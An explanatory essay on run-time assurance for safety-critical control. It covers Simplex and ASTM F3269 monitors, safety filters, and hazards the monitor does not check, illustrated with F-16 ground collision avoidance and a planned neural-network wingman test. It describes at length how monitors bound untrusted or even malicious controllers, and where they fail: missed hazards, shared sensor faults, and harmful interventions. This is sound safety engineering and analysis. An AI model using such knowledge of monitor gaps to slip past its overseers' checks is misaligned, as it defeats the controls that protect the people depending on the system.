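# Run-Time Assurance and the Hazards It Does Not Monitor

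## What run-time assurance is and what its guarantee covers

Run-time assurance (RTA) is a way of building control systems that allows software nobody can fully verify to steer an aircraft, a spacecraft or a road vehicle. This software, often a neural network, is the primary controller and performs the main task. A much simpler safety monitor runs alongside it and checks the system's state or its commands against stated limits. When the system is about to break a limit, the monitor switches control to a backup controller, which typically performs a simple manoeuvre, such as braking or climbing, that engineers can check thoroughly.

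Run-time assurance (RTA) is used because complex controllers are hard to verify. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022) note in their tutorial, *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, that a maker of commercial aircraft has to show that safety constraints hold under any failure more likely than about one in a billion flight hours. Flight testing alone cannot show this, and neural networks are often too complex for a rigorous proof. With RTA, engineers instead prove properties of the monitor and the backup controller, which are small enough to verify.

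The monitor checks a finite list of constraints, called the monitored set. An unmonitored constraint is a condition that matters for safety or lawful operation but is not on that list. Something other than the monitor must keep the system from violating it.

### One control cycle

A vehicle is 0.9 metres from a wall and rolling towards it at 1.3 metres per second. Its controller issues a new command ten times a second, and each command can set any acceleration between −1 and +1 metres per second squared. Full braking would stop the vehicle in 0.845 metres, so it is still safe, by about five centimetres.

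The cycle begins with the sensors, which supply a position and a speed. Software at the entrance to the monitor rejects impossible values, such as a compass heading of 400 degrees, and compares measurements with one another. Meanwhile, the primary controller proposes full acceleration. Before the command reaches the motor, the monitor calculates that a tenth of a second later the vehicle would be 0.765 metres from the wall and moving at 1.4 metres per second. It needs 0.98 metres to stop from that speed, so the monitor rejects the command. A switch then connects the motor to the backup controller, which can only apply full braking. When the cycle starts again at the next tick, the vehicle is 0.775 metres from the wall, moving at 1.2 metres per second. It now needs 0.72 metres to stop, so it still has its five-centimetre margin.

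The monitor treats the primary controller as a black box, so this procedure works the same way regardless of why the controller commanded acceleration. A human driver could fill the controller's role equally well.

The designer must also decide when the primary controller regains control of the vehicle. In what Hobbs and colleagues call an unlatched design, this happens as soon as the danger condition clears. This can cause chatter, a rapid switching between the two controllers that wears out actuators and jolts passengers. A latched design keeps the backup in control until a release condition is met, such as a fixed time passing or a human operator resetting the system.

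### From Simplex to an aviation standard

The arrangement comes from work on factory control software in the early 1990s, when a group at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute was working on plants that kept outdated software because a faulty upgrade could stop production. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a research department whose improved process never reached the production line because the last attempt to change the code had shut the process down and the line manager did not want another. The standard protection was to run identical software on several computers and take the majority's output. However, identical copies share the same design errors. Voting also blocks improvement, because an upgrade has no effect if engineers install it on only a minority of the machines,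 and the system fails if they install it on the majority and it contains a bug.

The Simplex architecture lets the old and new controllers behave differently, as long as both satisfy the same requirements. A trusted controller stands ready while the new one runs, and takes over if the new one breaks the requirements. Sha and colleagues demonstrated this on an inverted pendulum, a rod that a computer has to keep balanced upright. Audience members could rewrite the control software while it ran and add any bugs they liked, and the group reported that control performance could improve but not degrade. Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998), in *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*, applied the scheme to a deposition process used in making semiconductors. By 2001 Sha had summed up the approach as "using simplicity to control complexity", and Crenshaw (2008), a doctoral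 student of Sha's, described it as a general way to keep the safety of one algorithm while gaining the features of another.

In 1995, Sha and colleagues separated performance specifications, such as how quickly a machine responds, from safety specifications, which rule out "mishap states", the states in which damage or injury occurs. Simplex protects only against the mishap states that someone has specified.

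Aviation adopted the idea under the name run-time assurance, and ASTM, a standards organisation, published a practice for it in 2017. The current edition, F3269-21, approved in July 2021, is titled *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems*. It was written mainly for unmanned aircraft. The components are the same as in the braking example, but with different names: a "complex function" (the primary controller), an input manager, a safety monitor, a switch and one or more "recovery functions" (backup controllers). The monitor acts at a trigger threshold set inside the real limits to leave time to detect the problem, switch over and recover.

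The standard's most useful idea is coverage. Let D_M be the set of operating points at which some monitor can reliably detect misbehaviour, and D_RF the set at which some backup controller can reliably keep the aircraft safe. The coverage of the whole system is the overlap:

D_RTA = D_RF ∩ D_M

The architecture does not bound behavior outside D_RTA, and ASTM requires designers to use the system only inside it. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, members of the group that drafted the new edition, explain in *ASTM F3269* that wherever a monitor or a backup is missing, the designer must therefore build one or forbid the aircraft to operate there.

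That rule is strict about where an aircraft may fly, but it doesn't establish whether the limits are the right ones. ASTM defines a safe state as one within acceptable limits, and defines the bounds as the acceptable limits that keep the system in a safe state. These definitions are circular, which is reasonable because the limits themselves have to come from a separate safety assessment. Coverage can therefore be full even if the list of limits is incomplete.

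### Safe sets and forward invariance

The mathematics makes the edge of the protection exact. Write x for the state of the system, a list of numbers such as positions, speeds and remaining fuel. Each constraint on the list becomes a function φ_i(x), which is zero or positive when the constraint holds. If two aircraft must stay 30 metres apart, φ is their distance minus 30. With M constraints on the list, the states that satisfy all of them form the constraint set:

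C_A = { x : φ_i(x) ≥ 0 for i = 1, …, M }

Satisfying the constraints now is not enough. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour has not hit anything, and it will. The monitor therefore has to defend a smaller region, the safe set, which leaves out the states from which a violation is already unavoidable:

C_S = { x : h_i(x) ≥ 0 for every i }, with C_S contained in C_A

For the vehicle and the wall, let d be the distance and v the speed towards the wall. The constraint is φ = d ≥ 0. The safe set needs h = 2d − v² ≥ 0, which is another way of writing that the stopping distance v²/2 must fit into d. (When the vehicle is standing still or backing away, h is simply d.)

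What makes such a set safe is forward invariance: a system that starts inside it stays inside it. In symbols,

x(t₀) ∈ C_S ⟹ x(t) ∈ C_S for all t ≥ t₀

where t₀ is the starting time. Invariance belongs to the system together with a particular controller, and a set that is invariant under hard braking need not be so under gentle braking. The usual test looks only at the boundary, where h = 0, and requires that h is not decreasing there. Under full braking the vehicle passes. The distance term 2d falls at the rate 2v, the term v² falls at the same rate, and h stays constant, which is why the five centimetres survived in the example above. With several constraints one control law has to keep all the h_i non-negative together. A manoeuvre that protects each of them separately will not do if one calls for braking and another for speed.

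Finding C_S is the hard part. Engineers can compute it in advance, which works for simple systems but quickly becomes intractable for complicated ones. Alternatively, the monitor can simulate the backup manoeuvre at every cycle and check that it satisfies the constraints until it reaches a known safe condition, such as a parked car or an aircraft flying a holding circle. Simulation also makes it possible to use a backup controller that engineers haven't verified beforehand, as Mehmood, Bak and colleagues (2021) did in *Safe CPS from Unsafe Controllers* (CPS stands for cyber-physical systems, computers that act on the physical world). As Hobbs and colleagues explain it, a backup controller of unknown quality only proposes escape routes. The monitor checks each one, and if no new proposal passes, the system follows the last route that did.

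### Switching and filtering

Simplex is a switch: the actuators receive either the primary controller's command or the backup's. A safety filter instead alters the command as little as it can. At every cycle it solves a small optimisation problem:

u_act = the u in U that minimises ‖u − u_des‖²

subject to L_f h_i(x) + L_g h_i(x) u + α(h_i(x)) ≥ 0 for every i

u_des is the primary controller's desired command, u_act is the command the actuators receive, and U is the set of commands the actuators can carry out. The double bars measure the distance between two commands. The second line assumes the system moves according to ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, where f describes how the state drifts by itself and g how commands push it. L_f h_i(x) is the rate at which h_i changes through drift, and L_g h_i(x) u is the rate the command adds. α is zero at zero and increases with its argument, so h_i may fall quickly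 far inside the safe set, where α(h_i) is large, but may not fall at all at the boundary, where α(h_i) is zero.

For the vehicle and the wall, the constraint is −2v(1 + u) + α(h) ≥ 0. With α(h) = h and the vehicle two metres from the wall at one metre per second, h = 3 and the constraint becomes u ≤ 0.5, so the filter reduces a request for full acceleration to half acceleration. At 0.9 metres and 1.3 metres per second, the same filter requires at least about 96 per cent of full braking. The steeper α is, the later and more abruptly the filter intervenes. Deciding how late an intervention may come is a separate design problem, and a central one for the F-16's ground collision avoidance.

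Filters avoid the abrupt change in commands that switching can cause, but they require more computation. They also depend on some permitted command existing at every state in the safe set, so Hobbs and colleagues recommend keeping a backup controller for cases where the solver finds none.

Engineers call such filters minimally invasive because they minimise the distance between the command they receive and the one they issue. But two similar commands can have quite different effects on a condition that the constraints don't include. For example, a small change in steering may put a vehicle in a different lane.

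### The conditional guarantee

The guarantee, in either form, is an if-then statement. Its premises are these:

1. The model predicts the system's motion correctly, or errs by no more than a disturbance bound the engineers have allowed for.
2. The sensors, and the software that processes their readings, give the monitor the true state x.
3. The system starts inside the safe set.
4. From any state in the safe set the backup controller can keep the system there, using only what the real actuators can deliver. (For a filter, some permitted command always exists.) The monitor and the switch themselves work as designed, and in time.

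If all of this holds, then φ_i(x(t)) ≥ 0 for i = 1, …, M and all t ≥ t₀, whatever the primary controller does.

The guarantee holds even if the primary controller is buggy or malicious, provided that the controller can act only through commands that pass the monitor. But Hobbs and colleagues state that guarantees derived from a model become invalid when the real system departs significantly from it. Engineers can add a disturbance term, such as one for wind, and require that the constraint hold for every disturbance in a chosen range. The model then doesn't have to match the real system as closely, but a gust outside the range still voids the proof. A smaller gap arises when a monitor simulates an escape route, because it checks the route only at separate instants. Strictly speaking, this proves nothing about the moments in between unless the engineers add a margin.

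The conclusion is as limited as the premises, because the index i stops at M. An example from Hobbs and colleagues shows what that means. A "chaser" spacecraft manoeuvres near a target in a circular orbit, and its monitored set has two members. With x₁ and x₂ as the chaser's position relative to the target (x₂ along the orbit) and x₅ as its remaining fuel, they are:

φ₁ = x₁² + x₂² − R² ≥ 0 (stay at least a distance R from the target)

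φ₂ = x₅ ≥ 0 (do not run out of fuel)

The backup controller can keep the chaser safe by parking it on the target's orbit, at least R ahead of or behind the target. The chaser keeps that distance from the target without using fuel, so both constraints hold indefinitely.

Suppose we extend the original example by adding a third spacecraft to the orbit, 2R ahead of the target. Avoiding it is a third constraint, φ₃ = x₁² + (x₂ − 2R)² − r² ≥ 0, where r is the distance to keep from it. If the chaser drifts to the parking place 2R ahead, φ₁ equals 3R², which is comfortably positive, and the fuel is untouched. But φ₃ equals −r², because the chaser has struck the third spacecraft. The monitor never acted, every premise held, and the guarantee remained true. The guarantee would cover φ₃ only if the whole safe set lay where φ₃ ≥ 0, and nobody had any reason to arrange that.

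### The case for run-time assurance

Proponents favor RTA because it separates safety from performance. The primary controller has to do many things well and grows more complicated as engineers improve it, while the monitor has to do only one thing. Hobbs and colleagues argue that verifying the monitor becomes no harder as the primary controller grows, and that engineers don't have to repeat the verification when they replace that controller. They see RTA as a near-term path to certification for controllers that no existing method can certify. ASTM adds that RTA could benefit aircraft makers commercially by letting them use, say, a mature automotive component that has a long service record but lacks the paperwork aviation requires.

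The argument for run-time assurance is most convincing at the Robotarium, a laboratory where outsiders submit code over the internet to run on small wheeled robots. Checking each submission in advance would take too long, so the operators treat the code as a black box and use a safety filter to keep the robots from colliding. Collisions are most of what can go wrong in an enclosed arena.

On a road or in shared airspace, much more can go wrong. The separation does not help with a constraint that RTA does not monitor. Protection then depends on people, on procedures, or on the primary controller behaving well, which RTA was supposed to spare engineers from proving. RTA's proponents partly concede this. Hobbs and colleagues regard RTA as an addition to some level of confidence in the primary controller, and ASTM advises designers against using it to make up for a poor primary controller. Hobbs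 and colleagues also consider RTA the wrong choice if a simple controller can do the job or engineers can verify the primary controller exhaustively, because RTA then only adds cost, parts that can fail and openings for an attacker.

### Four ways a hazard escapes the monitor

A hazard may go unmonitored because nobody identified it. This happened with the third spacecraft, and improving the monitor would not have helped because the hazard was missed before the monitor was designed. Finding such hazards is the job of safety assessment. One method, STPA (Systems Theoretic Process Analysis), looks for control actions that are unsafe in context even when no component has failed. Hobbs and colleagues quote a judgement that specification, or writing down what a system must do, is arguably the biggest bottleneck in verifying autonomous systems.

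Engineers may instead know of a hazard and deliberately leave it to a person or a procedure. A soft safety constraint is a condition that the system should satisfy but that no automatic monitor enforces. Engineers can have good reasons to leave a constraint soft. Some conditions are hard to write as an inequality over quantities that sensors can measure, and every constraint added to the monitor creates new chances of a false alarm, in which the monitor intervenes although the system would not have broken any limit. ASTM's standard allows a human to serve as the backup controller, and Nagarajan and colleagues report that flight-test programmes for autonomous vehicles commonly use a safety pilot as a "catch-all recovery function". This catch-all has no defined threshold and has not been proven to work. It depends on the pilot noticing the problem, understanding it and acting in time, which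 the guarantee's four premises do not cover.

A monitor can also evaluate a listed constraint incorrectly because its sensor data or its model is wrong. A range check rejects a heading of 400 degrees but accepts a heading of 90 degrees when the true value is 120. Comparison with independent sensors helps, as long as they do not share the error. The further ahead a monitor simulates its escape route, the more any noise or model inaccuracy distorts the prediction. Either problem can cause a missed detection, in which the monitor computes a comfortable margin when none remains.

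Finally, the intervention itself may create the hazard. Hobbs and colleagues use "innocuity" to mean that an RTA system's action has no unacceptable effect on the rest of the system, such as breaking a secondary safety constraint. They describe an aircraft with separate monitors for the ground and a geofence, the boundary of its permitted airspace. If both violations are imminent, the system may avoid the ground first and cross the geofence in doing so. A robot physically attached to another machine could damage both with a rapid escape manoeuvre that would otherwise be harmless. ASTM requires designers to rule out harmful transients at the moment of switching, but the manoeuvre that follows is only assured to be harmless under the conditions its designers considered. The chaser's backup controller would have steered it into the third spacecraft while moving it to its parking point 2R ahead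 of the target.

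## How F-16 ground collision avoidance times its intervention

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes over the controls of an F-16 when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. It is a run-time assurance system whose primary controller is the human pilot. It reached the F-16 fleet in autumn 2014, mainly to protect pilots who become disoriented or lose consciousness. Its monitored set is very small because the aircraft only has to stay above the terrain. Timing the intervention is harder, because the aircraft will crash if the system acts too late, and pilots who fly low on purpose will switch it off if it acts too early.

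### A dive over Arizona

In May 2016 a student pilot was flying an F-16 over the Arizona desert in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The turn drained blood from the student's head, causing gravity-induced loss of consciousness (G-LOC). The turn became a dive, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds.

In Hobbs and colleagues' account, the instructor, watching from another aircraft, radioed "two recover" as the student descended through 12,500 feet and again at 11,000. An automatic voice in the student's cockpit was calling out "altitude, altitude". As the instructor shouted the order a third time, at 9,000 feet, Auto GCAS rolled the wings level and pulled the nose up. Fighter Sweep, a military aviation website, puts the start of the recovery at 8,760 feet and 652 knots. The aircraft levelled off less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

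At that rate of fall, about four seconds passed between the instructor's first and third calls. The instructor noticed the danger before the system acted, but the only person who could move the control stick was unconscious.

Radio calls do sometimes seem to wake an unconscious pilot. In December 2025 a Taiwanese pilot lost consciousness in an F-16V without Auto GCAS and fell 14,000 feet, from 20,000 to 6,000. The pilot came round after several calls from a wingman and landed safely, according to NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026).

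### From the terrain map to the pull-up

Auto GCAS uses a stored digital map of terrain heights. Navigation equipment supplies the aircraft's position, speed and attitude (which way the nose points and how far the wings are banked). The software uses these to continually predict the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began now, and compares that path with the terrain ahead plus a safety buffer.

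As long as the predicted path clears the buffered terrain, the system does nothing, however steeply the pilot is diving. When the path touches the buffered terrain, the flight control computer takes over, rolls the aircraft abruptly to wings level, and then pulls up at about 5g, five times the force of gravity. This is the kind of switch, described in the previous section, that simulates its escape route in advance. Because it triggers based on the predicted path rather than at a fixed height, a slow, shallow descent can continue much lower than a fast, steep one.

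The system returns control to the pilot as soon as it calculates that the aircraft will clear the terrain. The pilot can interrupt the manoeuvre at any point, and a display shows when it starts and ends. A pilot who is conscious but disoriented can also trigger a recovery manually.

The F-16 has only this one recovery manoeuvre. A single manoeuvre is easier to verify beforehand and takes less computing than having the computer work out the best escape for each situation. It is also what pilots are trained to do themselves, which helped them to trust it. However, it is less flexible than a system with several escapes, which can wait to intervene until only the last of them still works. Experimental versions for small drones and cargo aircraft choose among three or more.

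### Why the system waits

The designers of Auto GCAS gave first priority to doing no harm, second to not interfering, and third to preventing collisions. Hobbs and colleagues report that this order was critical to pilots' acceptance of the system.

The requirements about terrain come after those for "do no harm" and "do not interfere." "Do no harm" means, among other things, that the recovery must not put the aircraft into an uncontrollable state, and that the system must stay inactive if any equipment it relies on has failed. "Do not interfere" means that the system must not activate during landing, and that the pilot can select the level of protection or turn the system off.

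Because of this ranking, the system takes over close to the last safe moment. A pilot making a low attack run and a pilot who has passed out may be at the same height, in the same dive, at the same speed. The monitor cannot tell them apart because it measures only the aircraft. Waiting helps distinguish them, because an alert pilot will pull up before it is too late. If the aircraft is still diving after an alert pilot would have pulled up, the pilot is probably not going to act.

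Engineers therefore had to find out when an alert pilot would pull up. They defined "time available" as the time left before even an immediate recovery would scrape the ground. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds, dive angles and bank angles, and started an aggressive recovery when they reached the limit of their comfort. After each run they rated the timing, their anxiety and how aggressive the manoeuvre had been. From these results, the engineers decided that an Auto GCAS activation with less than 1.5 seconds available would not count as a nuisance.

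The criterion is weakened by the fact that the pilots in the study knew they were there to judge a recovery, whereas a pilot concentrating on a target might pull up later. Pilots can select modes that allow for some of this variation. The "norm" mode keeps buffers that suit most flying, while "min" shrinks them for low-level flight and gives less protection.

The designers had good reason to worry about false fly-ups, meaning automatic pull-ups with no collision imminent. During development, one pilot told researchers that a single false fly-up would probably make pilots turn the system off, which could leave them unprotected in every later dive. Lifts call for the opposite balance, with doors that err towards reopening, because an unnecessary reopening is only a small annoyance compared with a door closing on someone.

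### The record so far

The development tests ended in autumn 2010. Air Combat Command, which supplies the US Air Force's combat aircraft, reported 103 flights and 1,670 automatic fly-ups without a failure. By 2016 more than 600 F-16s had the software, and the Arizona student was its fourth confirmed save.

The Air Force Research Laboratory's undated page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives the Air Force's latest count, crediting the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. The manufacturer gave a newer, slightly higher count on 2 December 2026, when the head of Lockheed Martin Israel said the system had saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, according to JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*.

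Counting an intervention as a save means judging that the pilot would not have recovered alone. That judgement is fairly safe when the pilot is unconscious in a steep dive. The Air Force Research Laboratory, which helped to develop the system, claims more broadly that 75 per cent of F-16 fatalities come from controlled flight into terrain, in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground, and that Auto GCAS can prevent 98 per cent of these. Even if both figures are right, about a quarter of F-16 fatalities would still occur.

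The F-35 has had automatic ground collision avoidance since 2019, and the US Navy is about to install it on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*. Taiwan has waited longer because its older F-16s have analogue flight controls, which the digital system cannot command without new hardware. Taiwan's defence minister expects to complete the installation by the end of 2027.

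### The time budget

Any intervention uses up time in four ways. Sensors must measure the danger, something or someone must decide to act, the controls must move, and the manoeuvre must take effect. All four have to fit into the time left before the system crosses its limit:

t_sense + t_decide + t_act + t_manoeuvre ≤ t_left

For a diving aircraft, t_left is its height above the ground divided by its rate of descent. The manoeuvre is easiest to count by the height it uses up. For a pull-up at constant speed v and load factor n (5 for a 5g pull), starting from a dive at angle γ below the horizon, the height lost is

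Δh = (v²/g) · ln[(n − cos γ)/(n − 1)]

where g is the acceleration due to gravity and ln is the natural logarithm. Dividing Δh by the rate of descent gives t_manoeuvre. The real pull-up lasts longer than this, because the descent slows as the nose rises, but the division expresses all four costs in the same unit. The formula also shows why speed matters so much: doubling the speed quadruples the height lost. The Arizona recovery had to start thousands of feet up because the aircraft was travelling at 652 knots.

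On 4 April 2018 a pilot of the Thunderbirds, the US Air Force's display team, lost consciousness while practising a descending half-loop in Nevada, and the crash was fatal. The U.S. Air Force's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* reconstructs the dive. This section uses measurements from the dive as a worked example, not as a test of Auto GCAS.

When the pilot stopped moving the controls, the aircraft was about 3,510 feet above the ground, with its nose 68 degrees below the horizon, and was descending at 38,500 feet per minute, or 642 feet per second. At that rate it would hit the ground in 5.5 seconds. The formula gives a height loss of roughly 2,200 feet for a 5g pull-up, without counting the roll or the time needed to reach 5g. The F-16's dive recovery procedures put the lowest height for a safe recovery at 2,300 feet. At the same descent rate, 2,300 feet accounts for 3.6 of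 the 5.5 seconds, which leaves 1.9 seconds for sensing, deciding and moving the controls.

Suppose that an automatic system needs half a second for those three steps, and that an alert pilot needs one second to notice the danger, one to decide and half a second to move the stick. Both delays are assumptions chosen for illustration. If both start at 3,510 feet, the results are:

| | Automatic recovery | Alert pilot |
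| --- | --- | --- |
| Delay before the manoeuvre | 0.5 s | 2.5 s |
| Height lost during the delay | 320 ft | 1,600 ft |
| Height when the manoeuvre starts | 3,190 ft | 1,910 ft |
| Height the manoeuvre needs | 2,300 ft | 2,300 ft |
| Margin | +890 ft | −390 ft |

The automatic system would not act at 3,510 feet, because the time available there is 1.9 seconds and a takeover would count as a nuisance. The time available falls to 1.5 seconds at about 3,260 feet. Because of its half-second delay, the system must detect the danger by about 2,620 feet. This leaves a 640-foot window for timing the intervention, which the aircraft crosses in one second.

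A human supervisor with a delay of 2.5 seconds would have to start reacting at about 3,900 feet, well before an alert pilot would be expected to pull up. At that height, the supervisor can't yet tell a deliberate dive from a fatal one. Even a supervisor whose attention never lapses must therefore either interrupt dives that were under control or act too late in the others.

The Nevada flight had such a supervisor, a range safety officer watching from a tower with a radio. The officer called "4, recover" just as the aircraft hit the ground, about six seconds after the pilot's last deliberate input. The manoeuvre was supposed to point the aircraft steeply downwards, so the late call is not evidence of carelessness. The pilot could not have recovered in time either. The U.S. Air Force investigators put the unconscious phase of G-LOC at 2 to 38 seconds, followed by 2 to 97 seconds of confusion,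 so even the shortest blackout would have used up the 1.9 seconds. The pilot began to pull back on the stick at 406 feet, one second before impact.

The time added by the safety buffer must also fit within the nuisance limit. In this steep dive, 100 feet of buffer brings the takeover forward by less than a fifth of a second. In a five-degree descent at the same speed, the aircraft descends only about 60 feet per second, so the same buffer brings the takeover forward by about 1.7 seconds, which alone exceeds the limit. Low-level flying therefore needs the "min" mode, whose smaller buffer leaves less room for errors in the terrain map or in the aircraft's measured position.

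### What the terrain monitor leaves out

On 6 May 2023, an F-16C equipped with Auto GCAS crashed near Osan Air Base in South Korea without the system intervening. The U.S. Air Force's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* traces the sequence of events to a partial loss of electrical power about 11 seconds after take-off, as the aircraft was climbing into cloud. The power loss invalidated the navigation unit's data. Auto GCAS reported a failure and shut itself off, which also disabled the recovery that a pilot can start manually.

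The pilot's main attitude display used the same data but gave no such warning. It kept moving in response to the controls while showing the wrong attitude. A little over a minute after the power loss, it jumped 18 degrees in less than a second, opposite to the pilot's input. The standby instrument disagreed with it, and cloud hid the horizon. The pilot had trained for instruments that froze or went blank, but never for one that kept moving but was wrong. The pilot ejected 710 feet above the ground, 2 minutes and 41 seconds after take-off, and survived with minor injuries.

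Auto GCAS did not intervene, as its requirements dictated, because "do no harm" takes priority over "prevent collisions". Without reliable attitude data, it could not have determined which way to roll, and a recovery might have turned the aircraft upside down and pulled it into the ground. Hobbs and colleagues describe almost exactly this case, a failed inertial navigation system, as one the design must guard against.

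Auto GCAS exists to protect pilots like the one in this crash, who was disoriented and descending through cloud. But the pilot and the monitor relied on the same navigation unit, so the fault that disoriented the pilot also disabled the protection. The count of saves does not reflect this dependence. Because the two failures were not independent, multiplying their small probabilities would have greatly underestimated the risk. ASTM's rule that designers must forbid operation outside the system's coverage is little help to an aircraft that loses its coverage in cloud. The U.S. Air Force investigators named the power loss and the weather as the causes but could not establish why the power had failed.

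Auto GCAS is also vulnerable to failures in other components it shares with the rest of the aircraft. Huang Yang-te, a former F-16 instructor in Taiwan, told NOWnews that Auto GCAS cannot work if the aircraft's mission computer fails, because the system depends on that computer's data. He was cautioning against blaming the lack of Auto GCAS for the loss of an F-16V at sea in January 2026.

Even when everything works, Auto GCAS does not activate if the aircraft is flying too slowly, because the recovery needs lift. A wing's maximum lift grows with the square of airspeed, so a 5g pull requires at least √5, or about 2.2, times the minimum speed for level flight. Below its airspeed limit, the system can only inform the pilot. It also stays inactive at an excessive angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, where a hard pull could cause a loss of control. Avoiding the ground,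 the constraint the system monitors, therefore depends on keeping up airspeed, a constraint it does not monitor. The Osan pilot had to deal with both constraints. The aircraft first lost speed in an overly steep climb, and the pilot then used the failing display to recover.

The ground-avoidance constraint cannot apply during landing, because the aircraft has to reach the ground. A monitor for that phase would need different limits, to check whether the aircraft was descending onto the runway at an acceptable speed.

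The terrain map also contains no other aircraft. The designers barred Auto GCAS from activating during aerial refuelling because a sudden pull-up near a tanker could be disastrous. A separate design, the Automatic Air Collision Avoidance System, addresses mid-air collisions and considers nine possible manoeuvres. Without it, the pilot remains responsible for keeping clear of nearby aircraft.

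## An AI wingman whose safety pilot guards what the monitor leaves out

In 2022 the Air Force Research Laboratory analysed a planned flight test called "Have Leash". A neural network would fly a wingman into formation with a crewed aircraft, and an RTA system would keep the two apart, a task that Auto GCAS leaves to the pilot. A safety pilot on board the wingman would watch for dangers that the RTA system does not monitor.

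Have Leash is hypothetical. In *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control*, Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022) set out to identify its safety requirements before anyone built it, so their paper is a design study and reports no flights. It is useful because they listed several conditions that the RTA system would leave unprotected and made a person responsible for them.

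### The planned test

The neural network's task is a rejoin, which means steering the wingman from well away from the lead aircraft to a set position behind it and holding it there. Engineers would train the network by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error in simulation, with rewards for good behaviour and penalties for bad. The wingman stands in for an unmanned aircraft but carries at least two people. The safety pilot flies it to the test range, watches during each test and can take control at any time. A test engineer switches the network on and off.

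Hobbs and colleagues considered two aircraft for the wingman, a Learjet and the X-62 VISTA (a modified F-16). Both can imitate the handling of other aircraft. AI agents later flew the X-62 in 12 test flights by the Air Force Research Laboratory and its partners in December 2022, but those flights tested fighter manoeuvres.

The planned conditions are easy. The aircraft fly in daylight and clear weather, within an altitude range that rules out hitting the ground. The lead flies preplanned manoeuvres, and the team simulates every scenario first. If another aircraft comes close, the safety pilot takes over. Hobbs and colleagues also assume that the pilots or the ground crew will notice whenever conditions depart from the plan. This assumption is important because no automatic monitor checks it.

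An earlier project, Have Raider, also tested an automatic rejoin, using conventional control software. The aircraft had an automatic system for avoiding mid-air collisions, but it only recorded when it would have acted, and the safety pilot was the main protection against a collision. In Have Leash, the automatic system acts first and the pilot is its backup.

### Finding hazards when nothing has broken

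Older methods of hazard analysis divide a system into components and examine how each could fail. STPA also covers accidents in which every component works. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the example of a Tupolev airliner that landed in Moscow in 2012. To prevent an accident in the air, its software blocked the thrust reversers, which slow an aircraft on the runway, unless sensors showed that it was on the ground. After a soft touchdown in a crosswind, the switches that detect weight on the wheels did not activate, so the reversers stayed shut. The pilots expected them to open and raised engine power to stop sooner. This pushed the aircraft forwards into a highway embankment.

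An STPA begins with a list of unacceptable losses and the hazards that could lead to them. The analysts then draw the control structure, a diagram of which people and machines send commands to which others and what information comes back. For each command, they ask when it would be unsafe and how that situation could arise. A command, or control action, can be unsafe in four ways, which the table applies to the commands that Have Leash's RTA system sends towards the aircraft's controls. The last example is an illustration, and the others follow scenarios in the analysis by Hobbs and colleagues.

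| Type of unsafe control action | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Provided in the wrong context | The RTA system receives a wrong position for the lead and commands an unsafe turn. |
| Not provided when needed | The crew switch the RTA system off, then on again when the wingman is already too close for it to find a safe command. |
| Provided too early or too late | The calculation takes longer than its time slot, and the correction arrives too late. |
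| Continued for too long or too short a time | A turn away from the lead continues until the wingman leaves its permitted airspace. |

In the second example, the RTA system may be working perfectly, but its guarantee requires the aircraft to start inside the safe set, and the crew has violated that condition. The analysis led Hobbs and colleagues to add a check to the crew's interface that confirms the wingman is far enough from both the lead and the airspace boundary before a test begins. They also found that a speed command in feet per second could reach a component that expects knots, even with both components working as their designers intended.

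Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison so far, STPA found all the accident scenarios that older methods found, and many more. STPA is their own method, and finding more scenarios does not show that none remain. The result still depends on what the analysts think to ask. Hobbs and colleagues describe their detailed tables as work in progress and the requirements as early ones.

### Three layers of protection

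The innermost layer, the RTA filter, is a safety filter with two tasks, to keep the wingman inside a geofence and to keep it a minimum distance from the lead. The constraint for distance is

φ = √[(E_W − E_L)² + (N_W − N_L)² + (U_W − U_L)²] − ρ_c ≥ 0

where E, N and U are positions to the east, to the north and upwards, W and L stand for the wingman and the lead, and ρ_c is the minimum distance.

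An envelope monitor checks measures of the wingman's flight, such as airspeed, angle of attack, roll rate and load factor, against fixed limits. If the aircraft crosses one of these limits, a safety trip disconnects both the network and the RTA filter and gives control to the safety pilot. The limits are narrower than the aircraft's own, which leaves the pilot some room to recover.

The safety pilot backs up the RTA filter on separation and airspace. Only the pilot watches for violations of the soft safety constraints.

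Hobbs and colleagues list six hazards. Matching them with the duties of the three layers gives this allocation:

| Hazard | Main automatic protection | What people or procedures must cover |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The aircraft comes too close to another aircraft or terrain | RTA filter, for the lead aircraft | Other traffic; terrain, by means of the altitude limits |
| The aircraft loses control | Envelope monitor | Jet wash; recovery after a trip |
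| The aircraft leaves its permitted airspace | RTA filter | Backup if the filter fails |
| A manoeuvre is violent enough to harm the pilot or overstress the aircraft | Envelope monitor | Recovery after a trip |
| The aircraft does not keep its test data | None of the three layers; a separate recorder | Response to an alert that recording has failed |
| The aircraft does not carry out the planned operation | None | Planning, and restraint in taking over |

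Guarding against the other hazards can worsen the last one, because every takeover by the pilot ends a test early. Hobbs and colleagues count this as a loss partly because someone then has to fly the test again, which adds risk.

The three layers depend on one another, so they are not three independent chances to catch a mistake. The envelope monitor has no recovery manoeuvre of its own, so every trip relies on the safety pilot. The pilot takes control by sending a request through the monitor, and a fault there could block it. Hobbs and colleagues therefore require a faulty monitor to give the pilot control by default and to inform the pilot of the fault.

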